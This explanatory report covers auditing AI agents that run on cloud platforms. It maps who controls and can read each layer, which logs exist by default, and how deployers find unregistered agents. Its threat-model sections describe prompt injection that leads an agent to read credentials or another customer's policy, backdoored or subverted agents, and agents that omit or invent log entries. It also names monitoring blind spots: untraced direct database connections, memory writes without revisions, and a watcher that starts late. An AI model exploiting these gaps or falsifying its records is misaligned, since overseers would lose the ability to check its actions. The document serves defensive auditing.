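# Detecting and auditing AI agents that run on infrastructure their deployer does not control

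## What a hosted agent consists of and who controls each part

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model chooses the next action. The model alone only turns text into text. Ordinary software around it supplies a task, carries out each action the model chooses (such as querying a database, sending an email or running code) and returns the result to the model. This loop continues until the model produces a final answer. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), guidance from the US government agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, describes an agent as usually combining at least one generative model with "scaffolding software that equips it with tools". Engineers often call the part of that software that runs the loop the harness.

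Many organisations run their agents on rented platforms, which Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Cloudflare and Databricks all sell. The deployer, the organisation that puts an agent to work, is responsible for what the agent does. The provider, the company that owns or operates the machines, has most of the means to find out what the agent did. *A Case for the Accountable Cloud* (Haeberlen, 2009) described this split before language-model agents existed. The customer reaches the machines only over a network and so learns little about them, while the provider does not know what the customer's software is supposed to do. When something breaks, each side tends to suspect the other first, and neither can easily prove its case to an arbitrator.

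A hypothetical insurer runs a claims agent on a managed cloud platform. The agent reads policy records from the insurer's database, answers policyholders and keeps a long-term memory that it writes to and reads from across sessions. A human claims handler decides on payment. This kind of product is ordinary. Insurance Journal's *OutSystems Introduces Agentic Claims Solution to Modernize Policyholder Experiences* (2026) carries a software company's announcement of a system that connects agents to existing claims systems and keeps coverage, liability and payment decisions separate.

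### One request, from prompt to reply

A policyholder reports in the insurer's app that a pipe has burst in her kitchen. The app, which the insurer runs, attaches a session identifier and sends the message to the provider. The provider's control plane, the systems that create, configure, schedule and delete customers' workloads, checks the caller's permission and assigns the session a place to run. On AgentCore Runtime, the agent-hosting service of Amazon Web Services (AWS), each session runs in its own microVM, a small, quick-starting virtual machine. Later messages with the same identifier go to the same microVM, according to AWS's *Use isolated sessions for agents*, which also describes the separate microVMs. AWS does not check which user belongs to which session, so if the insurer's app attaches the wrong identifier, one policyholder can enter another's conversation even though the platform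 is working as documented.

The harness now assembles a transcript from the insurer's standing instructions, the new message, anything said earlier in the session, and the notes about this policyholder in long-term memory. It sends the transcript to the model service, which may belong to a different company.

What comes back has two parts, some text and a set of tool calls. Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues (2025), in *VET Your Agent*, give this loop a compact definition. An agent is a pair (Core, 𝒯), where 𝒯 is the set of tools it may use and Core is the language model, treated as a function. Core takes a transcript h and returns an output y together with a set of calls (t, x), each naming a tool t and an input x. The harness runs each call, appends the result r to the transcript and calls Core again. The full record of a run is its execution trace:

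τ = ((y⁰, T⁰), (y¹, T¹), …, (yⁿ, Tⁿ)), where each Tʲ is the set of triples (t, x, r) from step j.

For the burst pipe, the trace might have three steps. T⁰ holds a policy lookup, with the policy number as x and the policy record as r. T¹ holds a memory write, with a note about water damage as x. The last step has an empty T, and its y is the reply the policyholder reads.

The lookup needs a credential for the insurer's database, and platforms differ in where they put it. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, an engineering post about the AI company's own hosting service, describes keeping credentials in a separate vault. A proxy takes the tool call, fetches the credential and contacts the outside service, so the harness never handles the credential. In an earlier design, code written by the model, Claude, ran in the same container as the credentials, so a prompt injection (an instruction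 planted in material the agent reads) "only had to convince Claude to read its own environment". By contrast, AWS's *Security best practices for AgentCore Runtime* warns that any code inside the microVM can obtain the credentials of the role the deployer has assigned to the agent. If a malicious claim attachment got code running there, that code could do whatever the role permits, which might include reading every policy on file if the insurer had given the role too much access.

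After the reply, the session sits idle. By default, AWS ends the microVM after 15 minutes without activity, or after eight hours regardless of activity, and states that it then sanitises the memory. The conversation, files and intermediate results held in the session are also lost unless the deployer has set up persistent storage. The note about water damage remains in a separate service and can enter the transcript of the next claim. If the note is false, it can still be there after the conversation that might have explained it is gone.

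### Who operates each layer and who can read it

The execution trace covers only the top of the stack. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono et al., 2025) lists five parties to a hosted agent: the cloud operator, model provider, agent provider, tool providers and users. One company often fills several of these roles. The table assumes ordinary hardware, and "can read" means that a party is technically able to read something, even if contracts or internal rules forbid it.

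| Layer | Who operates it | Who can read what it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware: processors, memory, disks | Provider | Provider staff with sufficient access; the deployer cannot |
| Hypervisor, the software that divides one physical machine into several virtual ones | Provider | Anyone who controls it can read the memory of every virtual machine above it |
| MicroVM or container | Provider creates and ends it; deployer answers for what runs inside | Deployer's code, from inside; provider, from below; another customer only if isolation fails |
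| Agent code and harness | Deployer on some services, provider on others | Whoever wrote it, and the provider |
| Model service | Provider or a separate model company | Its operator sees prompts and replies; the deployer sees the same text but not the model's inner workings |
| Long-term memory store | Provider runs it; the deployer's agent fills it | Deployer, through the provider's interface; provider, wherever it holds the encryption keys |
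| Tools | Deployer or outside companies | Each operator sees the calls that reach its own tool |
| Control plane | Provider | Provider; the deployer sees the records that the provider exports |

The party responsible for a part of a hosted agent can differ from the party with access to it. AWS takes responsibility for microVM isolation, kernel patches and the network infrastructure, and leaves agent code, access rules and defence against prompt injection to the customer. The customer is also responsible for everything inside the microVM, including interactions with a small server that AWS places there to manage the session. AWS encrypts the service's stored data by default with keys that AWS owns, which helps protect the data if a disk is stolen but not from someone who can use the keys.

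*When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026), a survey of hardware protection for agents, also points out that a provider with access to the hypervisor can read the agent's context in plaintext, whatever protections the application uses. Confidential virtual machines are designed to prevent this by having the processor encrypt their memory so that the host cannot read it.

Access to a layer does not guarantee that an operator can tell what is going wrong in it. When Anthropic kept the whole agent in one container, its engineers watched sessions through a single stream of events, in which a harness bug, a lost packet and a dead container all looked alike. They could have learned more by opening a shell inside the container, but it often held customers' data, so they mostly could not debug these failures.

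### Seeing a record and checking it

Suppose the insurer downloads the log of the burst-pipe session and finds the three steps in it. The record is visible, but it is verifiable only if the insurer could discover that an entry was false or missing without relying on the word of the party under examination.

Zhao (2026) argues in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that trust in a record depends on who wrote it and who could change it. In all sixteen agent frameworks that *Hearsay* (2026) audited, only the harness wrote the record. Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, regards that arrangement as broken in principle, because the code that misbehaves also writes the record.

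Zhao's central argument compares two imagined histories. In one, the claims agent made 400 policy lookups in March, all proper. In the other, it made the same 400 and one improper lookup that was never logged. The insurer holds an identical log in both cases, so no method of reading the log can distinguish them. Zhao allows an auditor to find a claim supported, contradicted or undecidable, and the only sound finding here is "undecidable". One authenticated violation can contradict a claim about a whole month, but supporting the claim requires evidence that nothing is missing from the log. Evidence of the log's integrity, meaning that no entry has been altered since it was written, does not establish its completeness.

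The insurer can check the agent's log against a second one, because its own policy database can log each lookup it receives. A lookup that appears only in the database log suggests that the agent omitted it, and one that appears only in the agent's log suggests that the agent invented it. A second log can still leave doubt. In a teaching case that Zhao constructs, a mail gateway shows four emails from an agent's account and the agent's log shows three, but people may also use the account, so nobody can tell who sent the extra one.

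Figuera lists five requirements for a good record of an agent's action. Neither the agent nor whoever runs it could forge the record. The agent's owner could check it with public infrastructure and their own keys, but the operators of that infrastructure could not read it. A separate party who was present at the event would provide it, and the owner could still retrieve it after the agent had failed. Figuera found no existing system that meets all five requirements. For policy lookups, the database log comes fairly close, provided that the agent's credentials do not allow it to edit that log. The log does not record model calls, memory writes or anyone copying the microVM's contents through the hypervisor.

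Some statements come from only one party and can't be checked against another record. AWS assures the insurer that it sanitises memory after a session, but the microVM is gone by then, and nothing the insurer holds would look different if AWS had failed to do so.

Haeberlen proposed a function for full verification, AUDIT(A, S, t₁, t₂), which a customer could call to learn whether the provider had kept agreement A for service S between times t₁ and t₂. It would return either OK or evidence of a breach. Haeberlen wanted it to eventually report every real breach, never report a false one, and produce evidence that an outsider who trusts neither party could check. Haeberlen would accept a system that only probably detected a breach, but not one that made false accusations, because providers would refuse a system that let a customer frame them. The paper called for research and did not offer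 a complete design.

### Five assumptions about what has gone wrong

How useful a visible record is depends on the type of failure. Five assumptions cover the cases that matter to a deployer, and more than one can hold at a time.

1. *The provider is honest and competent.* Its logs are accurate and its statements true. Seeing is enough, and the insurer's remaining worries lie on its own side: agent code, permissions, the matching of users to sessions.
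2. *The provider is honest but makes mistakes.* A storage migration loses an hour of logs, or a deletion job skips a backup. Nobody is hiding anything, so comparing records and asking questions both work reasonably well. Missing records still need care, since an approval absent from a damaged log may well have happened.
3. *Another tenant is hostile.* A tenant is any customer who shares the provider's infrastructure. Forough and colleagues credit such an attacker with the ability to infer secrets from the timing of shared caches and memory, without control of the hypervisor. The provider's logs remain honest, but a log of calls to the provider's interfaces may hold no sign of an attack that makes none.
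4. *The provider's staff or systems are compromised.* An intruder or insider controls the hypervisor, the control plane or the storage. Grigor and colleagues list what a malicious host can do: swap the model, tamper with inputs, fabricate or suppress outputs, and disclose only the results it likes. The logs may be in the same hands.
5. *The agent itself is subverted.* Planted instructions, poisoned memory or a backdoored model have turned it against its deployer, on infrastructure that works perfectly. The agent's account of itself becomes suspect. The provider's record of what crossed the microVM's boundary does not.

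When an agent has been subverted, NIST, NSA and CISA use the term "control incident" only for significant actions that nobody instructed. They exclude actions that result from a prompt injection or a deliberate backdoor, because an adversary gave the instruction. An investigator needs this distinction to find out who was responsible, but an auditor deciding whether to trust the agent's log can treat both cases alike.

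Planning for a compromised provider is reasonable even when the provider is a large company with a reputation to lose. Haeberlen grants that such providers are unlikely to cheat, but answers that break-ins, software bugs and disgruntled employees can produce the same effects as malice. These risks justify asking what would survive the worst case, but they don't show that the worst case is common. An insurer that spent its whole audit budget on rogue administrators could easily miss a failed deletion job.

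### What the insurer's auditor would ask

- Which agent code, which tool definitions and which model handled this claim?
- Does the log contain every policy lookup, outgoing message and memory write, and who besides the harness recorded them?
- What does long-term memory hold about this policyholder, which session put it there, and did a deletion request remove every copy?
- Could another tenant, or another policyholder, have reached this session or its memory?
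- Did the provider really destroy the session's contents afterwards?
- Did anyone at the provider read the policy records while the agent was using them?
- Did a claims handler approve the exact letter and amount that went out?
- Had any of this gone wrong, who would have noticed, and from which record?

Most of these are still too vague to settle. Zhao calls a claim auditable only when four things are fixed before anyone opens a log: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the obtainable records and who writes each one, and the rule for reaching a verdict. "Our agent is safe" specifies none of them. The insurer could instead claim that every insurance policy record the claims agent read in March belonged to the policyholder whose session was open, as version 3 of the access rule requires. The auditor would check this against the agent's log, the database's log and the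 app's table of users and sessions. One authenticated lookup of someone else's policy would contradict the claim. To support it, the auditor must match every lookup in a complete database log to the right session. The insurer itself keeps two of the three records, so the auditor could still check much of the claim even if the provider were compromised.

The insurer has no comparable basis for answering the question about the provider's staff. If the provider is honest, its own access records may answer it. But if a malicious administrator also controls those records, the insurer has no evidence that would show whether anyone copied the microVM's memory in March.

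## What the platforms' documentation says a customer can see

An auditor with those questions would normally start with the provider's documentation. It describes which records ought to exist and which of them the insurer had to enable in advance, since a log that was not enabled at the time cannot be recovered later.

AWS's AgentCore Runtime and Google's Agent Runtime (formerly Vertex AI Agent Engine) are general hosting services, and the insurer could run its claims agent on either. Azure SRE Agent is a finished Microsoft product that investigates faults in a customer's cloud systems. It could not handle claims, but Microsoft's *Security Overview* describes its isolation and storage in some detail. The table compares these three services, and "not stated" marks points that the guides named below do not specify. The text then covers Claude Managed Agents, Anthropic's hosted service. The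 comparison excludes Microsoft's general-purpose Foundry Agent Service and OpenAI's hosted agents, whose settings may differ.

| | AgentCore Runtime (AWS) | Agent Runtime (Google) | Azure SRE Agent (Microsoft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit of isolation | One microVM per session by default | A container; whether each session gets its own is not stated | One microVM per agent, with separate tool sessions for each conversation |
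| Longest run | 8 hours per microVM; 14 days on a newer option | 7 days | Not stated |
| Clean-up | AWS ends the microVM and sanitises its memory; optional storage stays | Google deletes the stored session after 365 days by default; clean-up of the container is not stated | The conversation stays until someone deletes it |
| On by default | Runtime log, metrics | Agent's text output, administrative audit log | Telemetry sent to the customer's monitoring account |
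| Default retention | Runtime log never expires | Text output 30 days, administrative audit log 400 days | Not stated for telemetry |
| Listing and exporting memory | Customer can list records and stream changes out | Customer can list memories and their past versions | Not stated |
| Log of access by provider's staff | Not stated | Available for the runtime, sessions and memory, but not for code execution | Not stated |

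### What counts as a session

According to AWS, an AgentCore session identifier stays valid after AWS stops the microVM running the session, and the next message starts a new microVM that can run for up to another eight hours. If the policyholder with the burst pipe writes every evening for a week, all her messages carry the same session identifier, but seven microVMs handle them. An auditor who asks whether AWS sanitised "the session" is therefore asking about seven machines. AWS also warns that file permissions have no effect on any persistent storage the deployer has set up, so any code the agent runs can read every file there.

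Each session runs in its own microVM by default, but there is now an alternative. InfoQ (2026) described an option, introduced in August, that runs agents on ordinary AWS virtual servers for up to 14 days and can place several agents on the same host. The cloud consultancy Classmethod points out that agents on the same host can share its local disk. An insurer that assessed the microVM service in spring and moved to the new option in autumn would have to reassess how well agents are isolated.

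Google's Agent Runtime can keep an agent running for up to seven days, as Mitchell reported in *Google Cloud expands Gemini enterprise agent controls* (2026). Google also sells sandboxes, closed environments where an agent can run commands and code. The sandbox described in Google Cloud's *Managed Agents API on Agent Platform sandbox environment* lasts seven days from the last interaction, so a sandbox in daily use never expires. Two agents share a sandbox whenever the deployer gives them the same environment identifier. A separate sandbox for model-written code can keep its state for up to 14 days, according to Google Cloud's *Code Execution*.

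Microsoft gives each SRE agent its own microVM. Within a conversation, the agent's tools reuse the same sandbox session, so files carry over between tool calls. Different conversations do not share a session, but Microsoft does not explain how it keeps conversations with the same agent separate. This would matter more to a deployer whose users must not see each other's data than to an engineering team that shares one agent.

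Anthropic keeps conversation history, sandbox state and outputs on its own servers so that a session can resume after a pause. Anthropic's *Claude Managed Agents overview* says the service therefore does not qualify, except when self-hosted, for Zero Data Retention, Anthropic's arrangement for not keeping customers' content. The stored state gives an auditor something to examine, but it also leaves policyholders' messages on Anthropic's servers for longer. To hold this state itself, a deployer can run the agent software on its own machines, which Anthropic also documents, but it then has to operate the infrastructure.

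### Which logs exist by default

AgentCore creates a log for the runtime when the deployer creates an agent, but the deployer has to set up almost all other logging, according to AWS's *Add observability to your Amazon Bedrock AgentCore resources*. AgentCore doesn't send logs for long-term memory or for the gateway (an optional entry point that applies access rules) anywhere until the deployer chooses a destination. The built-in tools, a browser and a code interpreter, produce no logs unless the deployer's own code writes them. AgentCore does provide metrics for all of these, such as counts, error rates and response times, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore generated observability data*. From these metrics, the insurer could learn that its agent wrote to memory 900 times in March, but not what it wrote.

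CloudTrail, AWS's record of calls to its interfaces, has a similar gap. AWS's *Logging data events* defines data events as operations on or in a resource, as distinct from changes to its configuration. CloudTrail does not log data events by default, but customers can enable this logging for AgentCore Runtime and AgentCore Memory at an extra charge. Even then, the entries may contain little detail. For calls through the gateway, AWS's *Understanding Gateway CloudTrail Events*, a page from the product's preview period, states that AWS redacts the contents of requests and responses. Such an entry can show that the claims agent used a tool at 14:02, but not whose policy it asked for.

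A deployer can get more detail in a few places:

- When someone runs a shell command in a session through AWS's command interface, AWS copies the command and a request number to the agent's log. CloudTrail holds the caller's identity under the same number, so an investigator can join the two, AWS explains. The guide makes no such promise for commands that the agent's own code starts.
- If the runtime is connected to the customer's private network, the customer can record which addresses it exchanged traffic with.
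- AgentCore's browser tool can save recordings, including network traffic, to the customer's storage, according to AWS's *Session management*, another preview-period page.

AWS warns that a caller who can reach the runtime directly bypasses the gateway's rules and filters. The gateway's log would also have no entry for that call.

On Google's service, whatever the agent's code prints goes to Cloud Logging without any set-up, according to Google Cloud's *Set up logging*. The developer therefore decides what this log contains, and an agent that prints nothing leaves it nearly empty.

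Google's audit logs do not depend on the developer in this way. Google Cloud's *Agent Platform audit logging information* sorts every audited operation into a category. Creating, updating and deleting a memory are recorded in the "Admin Activity" log, which the customer cannot disable. Retrieving a memory, running code in a sandbox, and creating, reading, extending or deleting a session are recorded in the "Data Access" logs, which are off unless the customer enables them. With the default settings, the audit log would show that an employee had deleted the note about water damage, but not that an employee had deleted the whole conversation about the burst pipe.

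AWS and Google Cloud also differ in how long they keep logs. AWS's *How do I restore or prevent deletion of logs or log groups* states that its logs never expire by default. But if someone shortens the retention period, AWS deletes everything older than the new limit, and nobody can recover it. Google keeps its mandatory audit logs for 400 days in a store that, according to Google Cloud, the customer cannot delete or alter. The default for other logs was 30 days when Sparr (2020) wrote *Increase Log Retention Using Google Cloud Logging CLI*, which describes how to extend it. Google Cloud's *Access traces and spans* also gives 30 days for traces.

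Insurance disputes often take longer than 30 days to arise. If a policyholder complained in the tenth week, an insurer using Google's default settings would have lost the agent's printed output and its traces. The stored session would probably still exist, because Google Cloud keeps sessions and their events for 365 days unless the deployer sets another period.

### What the customer can read in long-term memory

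According to AWS's *Create an AgentCore Memory*, a customer can choose how long to keep the raw events of a conversation, up to 365 days. The customer can list and read those events. AgentCore automatically extracts long-term memories from them, so a note about a policyholder may be the service's summary of what she wrote, not her words. To notice changes to these memories, a customer used to have to list them all repeatedly and compare the results. Classmethod's *I tried delivering Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Memory long-term memory events to Kinesis* tests a newer feature that sends each change to a data stream in the customer's account as it happens.

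Each time a memory is created or changed, Google's Memory Bank saves a new revision, which Google Cloud's *Memory revisions* calls immutable. If the service generated the change from a conversation, the revision also holds the extracted fact as it was before the service merged it with existing memories. Suppose the stored memory now reads "kitchen and bathroom have water damage" but the policyholder mentioned only the kitchen. The revisions could show whether the bathroom came from an earlier claim or appeared during a merge. They could also identify the session responsible, but only if the insurer had labeled each request with its source.

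Memory revisions expire after 365 days by default. If someone deletes the memory, its revisions remain readable for only 48 hours. A deployer can also turn revisions off for the whole store or for a single request. Code with permission to write memories could therefore change a memory and ask the service not to save a revision. The mandatory audit log should still show that an update took place, and the previous revision would keep the old wording until it expired. But if someone then changed the memory again, no revision would contain the wording in between.

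Anthropic launched memory for its managed agents as a public beta in 2026 (*Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*). Anthropic's *Memory Versions* documents calls to list, retrieve and redact past versions, and each version records who performed the operation. According to Microsoft, SRE Agent's memories persist, including lessons from past sessions and files of team knowledge, but the agent discards the raw results of its queries. Excerpts and summaries of those results stay in the conversation, so a deployer that had promised to delete a piece of data would have to look there too.

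### Access by the provider's staff

Google's Access Transparency partly addresses the problem of the insurer in the last section, which could not tell whether anyone at the provider had read its policy records. It logs what Google personnel do when they access a customer's content, and customers can enable it for any project that belongs to an organisation account. A table in Google Cloud's *Scale your agents* shows that the log covers Agent Runtime, Sessions and Memory Bank. It does not cover Code Execution, the sandbox that can keep its state for 14 days. Some kinds of access are also exempt from logging across all of Google's cloud services.

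AWS's security guide recommends several auditing measures for AgentCore, all of which record the customer's own callers, commands and network traffic, not the actions of AWS staff. Microsoft's overview of SRE Agent does not mention a log of staff actions either. These omissions do not show that AWS or Microsoft staff read more customer data than Google staff do.

Google writes the Access Transparency log itself, so the log is more reliable for detecting access by a curious support engineer than by an intruder who controls the systems that produce it.

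Google also lets customers manage the encryption keys for the runtime, sessions and memory, and AWS offers the same for its memory service. The insurer could then make the stored data unreadable by disabling a key. But the provider's service must be able to use the key while the agent is working, so the insurer's control of the key does not establish whether anyone read the data in March.

### Traces and spans

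OpenTelemetry is an open standard for the logs, traces and measurements (telemetry) that a running system emits about itself. AWS and Google both support it for agents. A *span* records one operation's name, start and end times, status, and attributes such as the model used. It also includes its own identifier and that of its parent, the span for the operation that started it. A *trace* is the set of spans for one request, linked into a tree by their parent identifiers.

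Google's agent toolkit produces four types of span, according to a copy of its guide that the company Kortix hosts. An invocation contains an agent run, which contains model calls and tool executions. With invented timings, the burst-pipe request might look like this:

| Span | Operation | Parent | Time (ms) | Attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | invocation | none | 0–4,200 | session identifier |
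| B | agent_run: claims-agent | A | 20–4,180 | agent version |
| C | call_llm | B | 40–1,210 | model, 1,900 tokens in, 60 out |
| D | execute_tool: policy_lookup | B | 1,215–1,400 | status OK |
| E | call_llm | B | 1,410–2,600 | model, 2,300 tokens in, 45 out |
| F | execute_tool: memory_write | B | 2,610–2,790 | status OK |
| G | call_llm | B | 2,800–4,150 | model, 2,350 tokens in, 180 out |

The spans show an engineer that the three model calls took most of the time and that the lookup succeeded, but they don't show the auditor which policy the agent looked up. Google keeps prompts and responses out of the spans and sends them to a separate store, where the customer can set separate limits on who reads them. The console shows the spans and the stored text together to anyone allowed to see both. If the customer picks Cloud Logging as the store, size limits apply. Google Cloud recommends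 Cloud Storage because it does not truncate long texts.

The same guide's description of a trace as "a factual, immutable record of the agent's behavior" is too strong for an audit. The guide itself says the deployer must first configure the agent to send traces. On AWS, the deployer adds a software library to the agent and starts the agent with a command that loads the library, which then monitors the agent from inside the same program. If the agent ran a script that opened its own connection to the policy database, the library might not detect this as a tool call, and no span would appear. At most, the auditor might notice an odd gap between two other spans.

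AWS says it can also produce its own span for each call to the runtime once the deployer enables this. The agent's code does not write this span, so an invocation that appears in AWS's spans but not in the agent's would be worth investigating. Because the format is open, the insurer can also send its agent's spans to a monitoring system at another company. The hosting provider could not quietly delete that copy, although the spans would still originate on the provider's machine.

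### Threat detection run by the provider

Google also offers a service that monitors the agent itself while it runs. Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Threat Detection overview* describes the service, which is part of Security Command Center, Google's product for security alerts. A "watcher process" collects information about the programs the agent starts, the scripts they execute and the software libraries they load. The service compares programs and libraries with lists of known malicious ones, checks web addresses in commands against Google's list of unsafe sites, and uses a machine-learning model to detect Bash and Python scripts that look malicious. If it identifies an incident, it reports a finding to the customer.

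The overview lists 35 of these runtime detectors, all labelled as previews. They look for signs of an ordinary break-in: a search for passwords or private keys, a shell that takes commands from a remote machine, an attempt to escape the container, mass deletion of files, and cryptocurrency mining. The service also distinguishes a malicious program that was part of the agent when the customer deployed it, which suggests that someone tampered with the customer's build process, from one that appeared later, which suggests that someone took over the running agent.

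A second group of detectors reads logs instead of watching the machine. They look for port scanning, agents investigating their own permissions, calls to outside projects, and exports of database contents to public or external storage. Google turns these detectors on by default, but several of them, including the one for agents investigating their own permissions, read Data Access logs, which are off by default for most services. A customer who hasn't turned on those logs could see such a detector listed as active even though it has no logs to read.

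The gap is larger for the claims agent. Text planted in a claim attachment could cause the agent to look up a neighbour's policy and put the details in its reply. None of the listed runtime detectors matches this, because the agent uses its normal tool and credentials and starts no suspicious program. The insurer would do better to check whether each policy the agent looked up belonged to the policyholder whose session was open.

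The watcher can take up to a minute to start, so it may miss the first events. It analyses events in memory and stores nothing unless it finds an incident. This protects customers' privacy, but it prevents an auditor who learns of a new attack from searching earlier events for it. If the watcher reports nothing for months, the agent may be clean, the watcher may have missed an attack, or it may not have been running.

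### Finding agents that nobody registered

All of this applies only if the insurer knows the agent exists. A marketing team may have deployed one on a cloud account that the security team never looks at. An organisation can search for such agents in four kinds of record, and each contains evidence of some agents that the others miss.

*Billing.* A charge for AgentCore in an account with no registered agent is a good lead, and finding it requires no technical access. The bill will not reveal an agent if an employee pays with a personal card, or if the agent runs on a general-purpose virtual server, which is billed like any other server. Small mismatches between the bill and the monitoring data are weak evidence, since AWS warns that its telemetry can differ from metered usage because of timing and precision.

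*Identity records.* A hosted agent usually needs its own account to reach company data. The security company Veza describes a product that lists each agent on Google's service, the account it runs as, and every dataset and storage bucket that account can reach. This can reveal an agent that has been idle for months, which billing records may not. An agent that uses an employee's login is harder to find, because the records show only the employee.

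A scanner can list the agents in a cloud account by calling the cloud's interfaces, but only if it has credentials for that account. According to documentation from NeuralTrust, another security company, the interface on Google's service returns each agent's name, status and framework, and Google's monitoring service provides request and error counts. The agent's tools and instructions are in a file in the customer's storage, so the scanner needs extra permission to read them.

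Audit logs might record the creation of an agent as it happens. Google's list of audited operations includes creating sandboxes and memories, but not creating an agent on Agent Runtime. The logs may record that operation even though the list omits it. The insurer could check in a few minutes by creating a test agent and looking for the log entry.

Connections from the company's network to an agent provider's addresses can reveal an undeclared service. Encryption hides the content, so it can be hard to tell an employee chatting with a model from an application that drives an agent. Once a hosted agent is running, its traffic may never pass through the company's network.

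Providers have begun to offer inventories of agents. Google's Agent Registry became generally available in July, according to Mitchell. According to AWS's *View observability data in CloudWatch*, its monitoring console has a page that lists a customer's agents, including some that run elsewhere, but only after the customer has enabled monitoring for them. An agent that someone set up in a hurry and never connected to monitoring would be missing from that list.

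All four methods are likely to miss agents that employees run in personal accounts, with company data pasted in by hand, and agents inside a supplier's product. For example, the company that prints the insurer's letters may have added an agent to its own systems. The insurer would see the same invoice, login and network connection as before, so it would have to ask the supplier.

### How far to rely on the documentation

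Documentation describes how a provider intends a service to work. AWS states in its security guide that agent code cannot "escape the VM boundary", but it gives no test results with this claim about the design. Google lists a detector for container escapes, so it presumably considers them possible. Both companies' barriers may be strong, but these pages don't show how strong.

The pages also change, often without notice visible to customers. Besides the new 14-day option, AWS has added a setting that sends an agent's spans to that agent's own log instead of a shared one, as Classmethod describes. An auditor's saved search of the shared log could then return nothing for an agent that was working normally. AWS has also changed its wording about AgentCore's network isolation. Google's guide to its managed-agent sandbox states that network access is off by default, but an outside developer, Schmalbach,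 describes Google's managed agents as having unrestricted outbound access by default. The two accounts may concern different versions of the product.

An insurer can protect itself against much of this with little effort. It can keep dated copies of the pages it relied on. It can also test the defaults in its own account by starting a session, writing a memory, deleting both, and checking which log entries appear and how soon. The test shows what the service did for that account on that day, which is better evidence than the documentation.

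Tests of this kind do not examine the host beneath the customer's workload. AWS's guide does not explain how AWS sanitises a microVM's memory or mention any record of this that a customer could obtain. Microsoft states that different customers share no data, computing power or credentials, but offers no way to check this. Neither guide tells a customer which physical machine ran a session, who else was using that machine, which version of the hypervisor it had, or whether an administrator logged in to it. Providers have good reason to keep some of these details private, because they would help an attacker.

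## What certificates, contracts and law let a customer inspect

A cloud provider rarely lets a customer examine the machine that runs the customer's agent, because the machine also holds other customers' data. The customer can instead rely on an accountant's report on how the provider runs its systems, whatever rights the contract grants and, in some regulated industries, a public authority that can inspect the provider.

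### What a SOC 2 report tests

The usual document is a SOC 2 report, in which an independent accountant examines a service company's controls (the routines and technical measures meant to prevent failures) against criteria set by the AICPA, the American accountants' institute. According to KPMG, the criteria cover security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy, and the accountant notes any deviation from a control's intended design. A company need not cover all five, and the report on ANS (2025), a British managed-services company, covers only security.

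A Type I report covers the design of the controls on a single date, such as 1 August 2025 in METR's *2025 SOC 2 Type 1 Report* (2025). A Type II report also covers whether the controls worked over a period of at least three months, typically six to twelve, according to arc42's *SOC 2*.

A hosting company might require a manager to approve every engineer's access to production machines. To test this control, the auditor would ask for the year's approvals and check the paperwork for a sample of them. The AICPA's guide for these auditors has a heading on sampling and another on controls that did not need to operate during the period, according to the contents list reproduced by the bookseller World of Books. A procedure for handling a leak between tenants could fall under the second heading, since a year may pass without a known leak.

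Suppose the provider's records show 100,000 session clean-ups and the auditor examines 25 at random. If a share p of the clean-ups failed, the chance that the auditor finds no failures is about (1 − p)²⁵. If 10% failed, that chance is 7%, so the auditor would probably notice. If 1% failed, which is 1,000 sessions, it is 78%. The chance that the sample includes the burst-pipe session is 1 in 4,000. The auditor may not sample sessions at all, because a common way to test an automated control is to read its configuration and watch it work once.

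The insurer therefore cannot learn from a SOC 2 report whether AWS wiped one particular microVM in March. These reports also do not guarantee protection against deceit. Bright Defense's *SOC 2 Type 2 Report Example* (2026), a vendor's sample, lists "purposeful circumvention" among the reasons controls may fail, and limits its conclusions to the period examined.

The insurer also has to check that the report covers its service. *Spring 2026 SOC 1, 2, and 3 reports are now available* (Bajwa, Jain and Murphy, 2026) announces downloadable reports for customers, covering 188 AWS services for the year to 31 March 2026. According to AWS's *Compliance validation for Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, AWS has assessed AgentCore internally against SOC and 18 other programmes, and outside auditors will test it in the next audit cycles. Progress since then differs by programme. In January 2026, AgentCore was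 not on AWS's list for C5, the German government's cloud security standard, but by November AWS listed it for FedRAMP, the US government's programme.

A listed service may include features that auditors have not yet tested. AWS counts generally available features as in scope and has auditors test them "at the next opportunity". The 14-day option appeared in August, so the audit for the period that ended in March cannot have covered it.

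### The AI Controls Matrix

An auditor who wants questions written for AI can use the AI Controls Matrix, a catalogue of controls from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. The alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Cloud Service Providers (CSP)* (2026) explains how to check a provider against the matrix, and *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026) does the same for customers.

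| Subject | What the auditor checks at the provider | What the auditor checks at the customer |
|---|---|---|
| Separation of tenants | Evidence of regular tests; monitoring that can detect one tenant reaching another | Whether the customer has assessed the provider's separation, for example from contracts, SOC reports or technical documents |
| Protection of logs | Hypervisor and session logs in write-once storage where feasible; means of detecting tampering | Application logs in write-once storage where feasible; protection from end users |
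| Access to logs | Customers can read or export the logs relevant to them; the provider records who opens its logs | The customer can reach its own logs and feeds them into its security monitoring |
| Missing entries | Samples of infrastructure records, compared with other events in the service | Samples of user sessions and model calls |

The provider's side covers the machines in much more detail. For sandboxing, the auditor obtains an inventory of the infrastructure, compares it with procurement records and other lists to check for omissions, and picks a sample according to risk. The auditor then looks for evidence that the provider has tested the hypervisor's boundaries and clears memory between workloads. No other check in these instruments comes closer to answering the insurer's question about what happened to the session's contents, but this one covers the provider's procedure rather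 than the session itself.

To assess separation, the auditor mostly reviews evidence from tests that someone else ran. The insurer then assesses the provider from the auditor's report. If the original test missed a flaw, even a careful auditor or insurer is unlikely to find it.

In its customer guidelines, the Cloud Security Alliance tells the auditor to confirm that the customer organisation does not rely solely on provider audits. It also lists the terms a service agreement needs, including logging capability, incident procedures and a right to audit. But the independent assessments it calls for cover the customer's own configuration and use of AI, and give the customer no way to test the host.

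### The AI Act's duty to keep logs

Article 26(6) of the EU's AI Act will require deployers of high-risk systems to keep the systems' automatically generated logs for at least six months, "to the extent such logs are under their control". *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed this requirement to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of a use listed in Annex III of the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. Most systems already in service on the relevant date are exempt from the rules until someone significantly changes their design.

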